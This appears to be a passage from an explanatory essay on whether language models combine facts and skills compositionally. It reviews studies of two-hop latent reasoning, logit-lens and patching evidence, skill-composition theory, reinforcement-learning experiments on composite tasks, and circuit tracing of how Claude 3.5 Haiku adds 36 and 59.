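Another way to rule out memorised answers is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such chains, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The test used 243 other chains, for which the models had learned only the separate facts.

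The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. Accuracy is all-or-nothing and might have hidden slight progress, so Balesni and colleagues also checked the loss in two of the models. Both gave the right answers no higher probability than answers shuffled at random among the questions. An early version of the work called this failure the "two-hop curse".

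The curse depended on how the models had learned the facts. Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language, though no text had connected her with him. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It combined roughly three in ten of the pairs of facts it could recall, a gap of about 70%.

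The models may fail because the facts are stored in the wrong order across layers. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and identifies Hay as Russ's wife only in a later one, it is too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were stored at random depths, the order would be right about half the time, and the models scored far below 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the higher ones, and the model still failed. They suggested that the cause was a mismatch in format. In training on separate facts, "Hay" is either an answer to produce or a word to read, so the internal state that produces the word may not work as the input to another lookup.

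### What the upper layers learn

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found strong support for a version of this idea in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. The network learned every fact individually, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. There were therefore four kinds of test question, depending on whether both facts, only the first, only the second, or neither had appeared in a two-hop question during training.

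The network improved on new two-hop questions only if it had already used the second fact in other two-hop questions. It reached perfect accuracy when it had used both facts this way, and later in training it also improved when it had used only the second this way. When it had seen the second fact only on its own, it stayed near chance however long training continued.

By the fifth layer, the bridge was usually readable from the network's activity. To test whether this was a reusable part, Zhang and colleagues used patching, taking the internal state for the bridge from a different fact with the same answer and putting it into the two-hop question. In the Orwell example, this would be like taking the state that stands for Orwell from a question about *Animal Farm* and using it in the question about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Early in training, the swap usually ruined the answer. It began to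 work as accuracy on new combinations rose, so the network had come to represent an entity the same way wherever it appeared.

The failures came from the upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, a conversion that a simple linear formula reproduces almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, and they had learned to do this only for facts that appeared as the second step in training questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal states, without using any new two-hop questions, accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed.

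This is a clear example of a network whose identifiable, reusable part is not enough to produce the behaviour. Someone who knew only that the network had learned both facts would have predicted success on all four kinds of question. If they had also known which facts had been used as a second step, they could have predicted which kinds would fail, though Zhang and colleagues found this rule by running the experiment.

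Larger models trained on ordinary text have similar trouble. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked a model for facts such as the birthday of a person's friend, in a set of 100,000 people. For people set aside for testing, the model almost always failed to combine the facts, even when it could name the friend and give the friend's birthday separately. Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't help every model either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used prompts that gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The prompts then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, which required both kinds of fact. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text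 removed most of that advantage.

These results do not establish a limit on what the largest commercial models can do. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap narrows as models get larger on questions about real people and places, though memorised answers could partly explain this. On current evidence, models can combine two facts without writing out the steps, but not reliably, and their success depends heavily on how the facts were presented to them.

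### Finding the bridge inside a model

A model's behaviour alone cannot show how it reaches its correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge inside LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

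They used the logit lens to read the bridge. A transformer turns the vector from its last layer into a probability for every possible next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer. If "Stevie" becomes more probable at that layer when the prompt mentions "Superstition" instead of "Thriller", the model has probably taken the first step. This happened in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They then altered the model's activity to strengthen the bridge. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those it made when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother.

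Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The rate varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of types both effects appeared more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first step but hardly any better at the second, which fits the later finding that upper layers often fail to use a bridge that the lower layers have supplied.

The best-known example of a complete chain comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates which features influence which others on the way to an answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the Texas features combined with features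 for capitals to produce "Austin".

The graph describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the model itself by suppressing features they had already labelled and grouped. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model give other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give completions that were not capitals.

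In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the intermediate step affects the answer as a two-step process requires. It also suggests that the later part of the process is reusable, since it worked with features taken from a different sentence. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the later part may work best with the kind of input it usually gets.

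Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step chain, and both contributed to the answer. They chose this example because their method worked on it, and they estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The example establishes that a large model can chain two facts internally, but not how often it does.

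### Two routes to the same answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, compared many kinds of task. Some used facts, such as the birth year of a song's performer or the headquarters of the company that makes a product. Others involved finding a word's opposite and translating it, adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, or rotating a colour and naming it. The prompts usually gave solved examples without describing the task, to avoid pushing the model towards working in two steps.

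Tests showed a compositionality gap across current models. It shrank as models grew, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. When the prompt also described the operations, the gap narrowed substantially for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

To see how the models reached correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded how highly the intermediate answer ranked among all possible tokens. The score is 1 divided by the rank, so first place scores 1 and fifth place scores 0.2. For the song "Heartbreak Hotel", they checked whether "Elvis" ranked highly at any layer before the model produced "1935". They used the best score from any position in the question, because the model might identify the singer at one word and the year at another.

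On some questions, the intermediate answer appeared clearly before or together with the final one. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this the compositional mechanism. On others, the final answer appeared without a detectable trace of the intermediate answer, which they call the direct mechanism. Most questions clearly fit one pattern or the other. In four of the models they analysed, 77% to 85% of examples had either a very strong or a very weak trace.

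The direct route has a possible explanation in the geometry of the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Take the task of going from a landmark to the capital of its country, and suppose that each vector had only two numbers:

```
Neuschwanstein    (1, 2)  + (2, 5)  =  (3, 7)   Berlin
Sagrada Família   (4, 1)  + (2, 5)  =  (6, 6)   Madrid
```

The same shift, (2, 5), leads from each landmark to the right capital, so a model could find the capital by adding this shift, without representing Germany or Spain. These numbers are invented. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and a single shift fits them only approximately. But Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the better a single shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer tended to be. In the same four models, the fit accounted for 61% to 75% of the variation between tasks in the strength of this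 trace.

They suggest that a model treats a combination as a single basic operation when training has given it a good representation of the whole, and works in two steps otherwise. The correlation does not prove this, and in another model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3, the fit of a shift for the second step alone also predicted the route, accounting for 51% of the variation. Nobody has yet shown that the models actually add the shift.

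The direct route would fall between Gareth Evans's two speakers. A model that uses it need not have memorised each landmark's capital, because the shift could also work for a landmark that never appeared with its capital in training. But the model does not derive the answer from the landmark's country and that country's capital. If it succeeded on new landmarks, it would therefore behave compositionally without using the compositional mechanism that the question seems to call for.

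Accuracy is a poor guide to which route a model takes. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate trace accounted for only 8% to 14% of the variation in accuracy in three of the four models, and 45% in the fourth. The intermediate answer was also often present when the model got the final answer wrong, so its presence is not reliable evidence that the final answer is correct.

In the experiments with invented facts, a model that names the creator of Nadia's favourite language must have combined two facts, since no text contained the answer. But even this result doesn't show that the model retrieves "Scala" when asked the question. It may have partly combined the facts during fine-tuning, if learning that Nadia likes Scala moved its representation of her closer to everything associated with Scala.

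### What a missing intermediate shows

One objection to the direct mechanism is that the logit lens can find an intermediate answer only if the model stores it in roughly the form it would use to output the word. A model might represent Elvis Presley in some other form. It might also use an intermediate that nobody thought to look for, as Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge for arithmetic. For instance, the waves that carry out addition in Llama-3.1-8B would not show up as an intermediate number.

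For tasks that a model could do in either order, such as translating a word and finding its opposite, they looked for both possible intermediates. They also repeated the analysis with a different decoding method, which inserts the internal state into a new prompt designed to make the model name what the state represents. The results were broadly similar, but the link with geometry was weaker and accounted for 30% of the variation between tasks in the smallest Llama model. The strength of that link therefore depends partly on the decoding method.

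Patching is a better check because it works whether or not anyone can read the internal state. Suppose a model is asked for the Spanish for the opposite of "hot", and researchers insert a state from a run in which it was asked for the German for the opposite of "big". If the state carries "small", the answer should shift from "frío" towards "pequeño". Khandelwal and Pavlick saw this kind of shift in the translation tasks. The German answer also became more likely, so the inserted state carried more than the intermediate word.

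For questions about the headquarters or chief executive of a product's company, patching had more effect where the trace of the intermediate was strong than where it was weak. If the weak-trace questions used the same intermediate in the same place, but in a form the lens could not read, patching should have affected them about as much. The difference therefore counts against the simplest version of the objection. However, the researchers used examples with a readable intermediate to choose where to insert the state, so they could have missed an unreadable one elsewhere in the network.

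The order in which answers become readable is also uncertain evidence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that, for multi-step questions, the final answer is often readable at the end of the prompt in the same layer where the bridge becomes readable at the start, or in an earlier layer. In Llama 3, this happened with four-step questions, and it became more common as the number of steps grew. Either the model does not work through the steps in order, or it can use a result before the lens can read it.

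The evidence for the intermediate step is stronger than the evidence for the direct mechanism. The swap from Texas to California is positive evidence that a model uses an intermediate step, while the evidence for the direct mechanism is mainly failed searches for such a step, a correlation with geometry and weaker effects from patching. It is reasonable to believe that both mechanisms exist, since Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut by a different method, but an answer classed as direct might still have a hidden step.

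The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct a model's knowledge. Suppose a company moves its headquarters and a developer updates that one fact in the model. A model that works in two steps should give the new city when asked where the maker of one of the company's products is based. A model that links the product directly to the old city may still give the old answer, even though it answers correctly when asked about the company by name.

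## Combining skills that were learned separately

A model has to combine skills as well as facts, and there are far too many combinations for it to practise them all. Suppose that using language takes 1,000 separate skills and that a difficult task draws on five of them, which can be chosen in about 8.25 trillion ways. If the training text had a billion passages and each used ten skills, it could contain at most 252 billion of these combinations, or about 3%. A model that did well on combinations picked at random would therefore have to succeed at many that were not in its training text.

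*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also argues that a general system cannot learn every composite task from scratch, because the number of such tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. The system has to learn basic skills and then learn to combine them from a few examples. Researchers disagree about how well language models do this and what kind of training helps.

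### What a lower loss implies

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to show that a model could learn a vast number of skill combinations just by getting better at predicting text. They assume that the loss follows a scaling law and work out what a lower loss implies about the model's skills, without analysing how training changes the network.

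They begin by splitting the loss in two. Part of it is unavoidable, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The rest, the excess loss, reflects what the model has failed to learn. They use a published scaling law for a family of models called Chinchilla:

```
loss  =  1.61  +  406.4/N^0.34  +  410.7/D^0.28
```

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, an excess of 0.25 over the unavoidable part. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss falls by only 7%, to 1.73, but the excess halves.

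Arora and Goyal then connect excess loss with understanding, using a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns both readings equal probability will predict the surrounding text worse than it could. Arora and Goyal assume that multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?" could test understanding of any passage, and that a model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss.

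The theory then uses a graph with skills on one side and passages on the other. A line connects each passage to every skill a reader needs to understand it. To understand Winograd's sentence, a reader must resolve pronouns, grasp "because", and know something about permits and demonstrations. In the theory, every passage needs k skills, drawn at random, and a model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the passages connected to that skill.

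If a model fails on 10% of passages, its failures might be spread evenly over all skills or concentrated on a few. The random connections between passages and skills limit how uneven the spread can be, because each failed passage involves k unrelated skills. For a given failure rate and k, Arora and Goyal prove statements of the form "at least 80% of skills have at most 16% of their passages among the failures". The proof counts each failure against every skill the passage needs, even if only one caused it, so the model's real competence could be higher.

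The same reasoning extends to combinations of skills. If two passages that each need k skills are joined, the longer passage needs 2k skills, which can be regrouped as k random pairs. The model fails on the longer passage if it fails on either half, so the failure rate at most doubles. If scaling up halves the excess loss, the limit on the failure rate returns to what it was for single passages. The theorem then guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills that it previously guaranteed at single skills. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the excess loss takes about ten times as many parameters and tokens. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four.

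This would answer the counting argument, since the number of combinations a model can handle would grow much faster than its training text. However, the joined passage comes with no new questions, so a model can pass by using one skill in the first half and the other in the second. This step therefore does not show that the model can use the two together. Arora and Goyal deliberately do not define what combining skills means, which makes their theory very general but omits the process that the two accounts disagree about. The assumption that connections are random is also doubtful, since a passage about tax law is much more likely to need arithmetic than irony.

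The theory predicts that, at the same loss, models learn more from training text that needs more skills per passage, so university textbooks should be more useful than primary-school ones. Researchers could test this, but Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had done so.

### Tests of new combinations

SKILL-MIX, a test by Dingli Yu and colleagues (including Arora and Goyal), checks more directly whether models can combine skills. The model must write a short text that uses several skills picked at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or making a particular kind of logical inference. Yu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. By the counting argument, it had probably not seen most of those combinations in training. This is evidence of compositional behaviour, but it does not test the theory's claim about how fast competence grows with scale.

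In an earlier test, SCAN (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks, an older design, often failed to use a familiar command in new combinations. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, found that transformers became much less accurate at tasks such as multiplication when more of the steps depended on earlier ones. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on many small artificial languages could combine words about as systematically as people do. They called this training method meta-learning for compositionality.

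More recent experiments use reinforcement learning (RL), which developers rely on to improve reasoning. Answers to small problems are easier to check and reward than answers to large ones, so it would be convenient if a model could practise skills one at a time and then combine them without further help. In most of these experiments the model can write out its working, which avoids the main difficulty behind the compositionality gap.

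### Practising one skill at a time

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could combine pairs of mathematical skills it had learned separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters, on problems that needed one skill or the other but never both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, and on one type of geometry problem it rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On problems that needed both skills, accuracy typically rose by about six points or not at all.

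One pair consisted of finding common factors and finding the roots of polynomials. In training, the model might have to find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961, which is 329, or the real roots of a cubic. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, here shown with their factors:

```
x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1  =  (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)
x⁴ − 3x² − 4      =  (x² + 1)(x² − 4)
```

The answer is x² + 1. A model that found the real roots of each polynomial and compared the two lists would miss it, because x² + 1 is never zero for a real number. It would have to factorise further, or apply Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for whole numbers, to the polynomials. RL did not improve performance on this combination.

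Sun and colleagues chose their test problems so that applying one skill and then the other would not be enough, which makes OMEGA a test of insight as well as composition. The results depended on which skills were paired. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and most of the gain disappeared when they replaced either skill with a similar one.

Practising skills separately can also fall short when the task is a plain sequence of steps. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used data structures, ways of organising information in a computer program. In a single-step task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composite task, it might start with [1, 2, 4, 3], delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1,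 which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single-step or composite tasks, for the same number of training steps. Problems had a length of 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in testing. Training on single-step tasks improved performance on those tasks, but helped only slightly with long series of insertions and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on composite tasks improved performance on both single-step and composite tasks. Models from two other families showed a similar pattern on the alternating tasks.

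In the hardest task, models had to build a tree in which each entry combines results from two shorter stretches of a list. Models trained on single steps did those steps almost perfectly, but their accuracy on whole trees soon fell to nearly zero. Small errors accumulating over many steps can't fully explain this drop. If each of 30 independent steps succeeded 98% of the time, more than half the trees would still be right, so a forecast based only on the separate steps would have been much too optimistic.

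He, Li and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical bound:

```
chance of failing a composite task  ≤  C × error rate on single steps
```

C measures how well single-step training covers the situations that arise in composite tasks. At best, C equals the number of steps, so with 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the model fails at most 20% of the time. But suppose one kind of situation makes up 10% of the steps in composite tasks and only 1% of single-step training. C is then at least 200, which puts the bound on the failure rate at 200% or more, so it guarantees nothing. When a task has several branches, the model may also have to choose between available steps, which it never has to do when there is only one step.

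Transfer from composite tasks to single-step tasks is easier because the first step of a composite task is a single-step task. If a mistake in that step spoils the final answer, a model that does well on composite tasks must also do well on their first steps. The bound shows only that low single-step error does not guarantee success on composite tasks. A model could generalise better than the bound requires, but the models in these experiments usually didn't.

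A small trial with software tools showed the same pattern. Training on requests that needed one function call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several, but the reverse worked well. The model made the calls in parallel, so it did not have to use the result of one call in another.

### Practising some combinations

Models trained on some combinations of skills often learn others. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), using functions that change a string of letters. If f reverses a string and g repeats it, then g(f("abc")) is "cbacba". After reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions, models that already knew the separate functions could handle new pairs and deeper nesting.

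Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used the same 24 functions to compare different kinds of practice. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to problems with three functions. They then gave it 300 steps of RL on either single functions or problems with three functions, and tested it on new problems with four:

| Training | New problems solved |
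|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on single functions | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on three functions at a time | 42.6% |

The comparison favours combined practice, but it doesn't isolate the ability to combine. The model practises three functions in each three-function problem, so it may also have become more reliable at applying individual functions. If the four steps in a test problem were independent, a success rate of 81% per step would be enough to produce the best result, and 62% would be enough for the middle one.

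Another experiment addresses part of this objection. Kong and colleagues removed eight of the functions from RL training, then put them back either alone or inside combinations. Practice on the isolated functions did not carry over well to problems with more steps, whereas practice on combinations restored much of the lost performance. The same was true of routing, their term for which earlier results a step uses. For example, a later step might use the result of step one alone or the results of steps one and two.

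Models that had practised only on three-function problems also became much better at single functions, which suggests that they had learned something reusable and not just memorised whole solutions. Kong and colleagues go further, claiming that RL breaks worked solutions down into separate modules. They prove that such modules can be recovered from solutions under certain conditions, but their experiments tested the models' answers, not what happens inside the network. Showing that the mechanism is compositional would take something like the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California.

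### Longer problems and new structures

When researchers test a model by adding more functions to a chain, the new combination is also longer, so the model may have learned only to continue a familiar procedure for more steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, criticised earlier work, including that of Yuan and colleagues, for not separating this from learning to combine skills in new ways. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

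Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six. They did better than before this training, but with so many attempts, a model can score well even if each attempt rarely succeeds. A model with an independent 3.5% chance of success on each attempt would solve 68% of puzzles.

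To test new structures without making the puzzles longer, Park and colleagues removed all puzzles built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including versions with a fourth number. The model still learned to use the missing patterns, starting with the three-number one. It could already produce them before RL, but very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them. RL seems to have taught it when to use them.

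Some structures remained less reliable than others. For four-number expressions with division as the main operation, the share of correct answers was:

| Structure | Example | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) ÷ (C + D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers, then one | (A + B × C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One number, then three | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

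To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, one can write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), where the part in brackets equals one third. A model that writes from left to right has to commit to "8 ÷" before it writes the complicated part in brackets. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck and describe it as a fundamental barrier.

Their own figures for larger models make that description look too strong. The gap between the last two rows is 16 points in the smallest model but one point in the middle one and three in the largest. With subtraction as the main operation, the largest model did slightly better when the complicated part came last (86% compared with 84%). Ordinary fine-tuning also produced a different order of difficulty, so the order does not follow from the structure of the expressions alone.

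Park and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in computer-checked mathematical proofs. Among the relevant proofs used to fine-tune one model, 35% had most of the work in the second of two parts, compared with 29% of those the model wrote after RL. This fits the idea of a lookahead bottleneck, but it compares the model with its fine-tuning examples because the version from just before RL was not available.

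### Why the results conflict

The most direct conflict is between the findings of Yuan and colleagues and those of *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026). Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems were chains. In one chain, an unknown number times 5 gives 5, so the number is 1. Adding this answer to a second unknown number gives 1, so the second number is 0.

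All the models learned to solve the separate kinds of problem during fine-tuning, and some were also trained on two-part chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then used RL on chains with three to five parts. The models already trained on two-part chains improved substantially. The others did not improve, even though they had the separate skills and plenty of chains to practise on.

The experiments differ in two ways that matter here:

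| Study | Combinations in earlier fine-tuning | Problems used in RL | Effect on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | No | Nested functions | Improved |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Separate skills | Little or none |
| Park and colleagues | No | Combined operations | Improved |
| Kong and colleagues | Yes | Single functions | 4.8% to 14.8% |
| Kong and colleagues | Yes | Three functions | 4.8% to 42.6% |
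| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Yes | Chains | Improved |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | No | Chains | None |
| He, Li and colleagues | No | Single steps | Little or none |
| He, Li and colleagues | No | Composite tasks | Improved |

Differences in the problems used in RL explain most of the disagreement. Models gained little on combinations when they practised only separate skills, but practising some combinations usually led to improvement on others. The exception is the group in *Select and Improve* that saw chains only during RL.

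A possible reason for this exception is that RL can't strengthen something the model never does. Kong and colleagues prove a version of this, in which RL makes a step more common if the model already takes it sometimes and is more likely to earn a reward when it does. In Countdown, the model could already produce the missing expressions. But a model that has never seen a chain may almost never solve one with three to five parts, leaving it almost nothing to learn from.

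Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, which may have given their models enough early successes. Repeating the arithmetic experiment but beginning RL with two-part chains would test this explanation. If the models then improved, the two studies would agree. The models and tasks also differ, so the starting difficulty may not fully explain the different results.

In a separate experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL can greatly improve a model's performance without teaching it a new skill. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. A model that had learned both methods chose between them at random and got 47% of long problems right. RL taught it to match the method to the problem and to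 carry out both methods more reliably, which raised its score to 95.7%. A model that had learned only the forward method went from 57% to 58.3% after RL.

In both this experiment and Countdown, the models had to recognise which of their existing abilities a problem required. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* also finds that matching each basic skill to the right step is crucial. The need for this matching is easy to overlook when a test measures only whether a model has the separate skills.

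*Composition-RL* (2026), by Xin Xu and colleagues, proposes combining existing problems that have checkable answers into harder ones, so that developers can train models to combine skills without writing new problems. Kong and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on examples that cover every basic skill, then using different combinations of those skills for RL. When they left four functions out of fine-tuning but included them in RL, their model then solved only 36% of new three-function problems, compared with 55% when fine-tuning covered all the functions.

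Training models on composite tasks also has limits. He, Li and colleagues found only modest improvement on tasks that needed skills their models had not been trained on, such as organising points in several dimensions. Even the models trained on composite tasks became much less accurate as the trees got larger.

### Letting a program do the combining

Developers can also use ordinary software to combine skills. The program around a language model, often called a harness, decides what text the model receives and what happens to its answers. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) discusses the idea that such a system can succeed on new combinations even if the model alone cannot do so reliably.

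For example, in the list task, a harness could store the list [1, 2, 3], ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, save the answer, and then send only the new list and the next instruction. The model would not have to track the whole sequence. In terms of the bound, it would face fewer unfamiliar situations, and C would be closer to the number of steps. Some situations could still be unfamiliar, for instance if the list grew much longer than those in training.

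Composition would explain this system's behaviour very well. Anyone could read the program, identify each step, replace the model that carries it out, and reuse the step in another task. They could also estimate the whole system's success rate from the success rates of its steps. But the compositional mechanism would be in the program, so the system's success would not show that the network had such a mechanism.

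It would then matter who wrote the program. If a person wrote it, the system would resemble the COBOL program in Chalmers's example, whose organisation comes from its programmers. If the model wrote it, the model would still have to work out which steps a new problem needs. A harness could run Euclid's algorithm on the two polynomials from OMEGA and find x² + 1, but only after a person or the model had worked out that the algorithm applies.

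## Tracing a single answer through a large model

If a harness adds two numbers with a calculator, anyone can open the program and read the steps. A language model that adds them itself also follows definite steps, but they are an enormous number of unlabelled multiplications. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw attribution graphs, the kind of diagram used to find the step from Dallas to Texas. One of its examples is the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding 36 and 59.

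### Why neurons make poor units

Individual neurons are hard to use as the parts of an explanation because a neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition. A model has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction in the activity of many neurons, and many features share the same neurons.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three features. It can point them 120° apart:

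```
             neuron 1    neuron 2
feature A      1.00        0.00
feature B     −0.50        0.87
feature C     −0.50       −0.87
```

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activity of each neuron by the number in that feature's row and adds the results. If only A is active, A reads 1 and the other two read −0.5. The later layer can ignore negative readings, so it gets the right answer. If A and B are active together, both read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement works as long as features rarely occur together, and most topics are absent from most passages of text.

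In this example, neither neuron stands for B or C, and deleting neuron 1 erases A and weakens both B and C. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time could easily conclude that the layer has no meaningful parts, although it has three.

### A replacement that people can read

To recover the features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of the first. The imitation, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the small networks of neurons that follow attention in each layer. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, and its training discourages it from using many at once:

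```
loss  =  error in imitating the neurons' output  +  λ × penalty for active units
```

A larger λ reduces the number of active units but makes the imitation worse. In the 30-million version, an average of 235 units are active for each token. The units are the features, and researchers label each one by reading passages in which it is active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely.

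Substituting the transcoder for the neurons produces a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the best replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same token about half the time.

For a single prompt, researchers can correct the copy so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They measure how far the copy's output differs from the original's at each point, add the difference back as an error term, and fix the attention weights at the values the original used. The corrected copy may still arrive at the output in a different way.

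The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected copy. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each line shows how much one node contributes to another:

```
contribution of s to t  =  activity of s × weight from s to t
total input to t        =  sum of all contributions to t
```

For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. If other features contribute 2 and an error term contributes 1, the total input is 6. The first feature supplies half of it, and the error term's sixth is unexplained. Error terms have outgoing lines but no incoming ones, so tracing an answer backwards stops whenever it reaches one.

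Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Ameisen and colleagues therefore delete the nodes and lines that matter least to the answer, then group the remaining features by hand. In one prompt, the word "Digital" activated three features for its different uses. All three mattered only because "Digital" begins with D, so the researchers grouped them into one box.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

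One path through the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be wrong by several units without changing the answer, and the model never has to carry the 1.

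The model needs an intermediate step, such as the lookup, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must pass the threshold. The feature would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

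Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by setting groups of features in the real model to the opposite of their normal values, which is a stronger change than switching them off. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, with the same tens digit as before but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 would. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but not the last digit.

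These results are good evidence that the model has two separable parts with different functions. But if losing the 6 makes the model add 9 to itself, losing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, whereas it answered 91. The graph predicts which path a change will disrupt, but it does not reliably predict the resulting answer.

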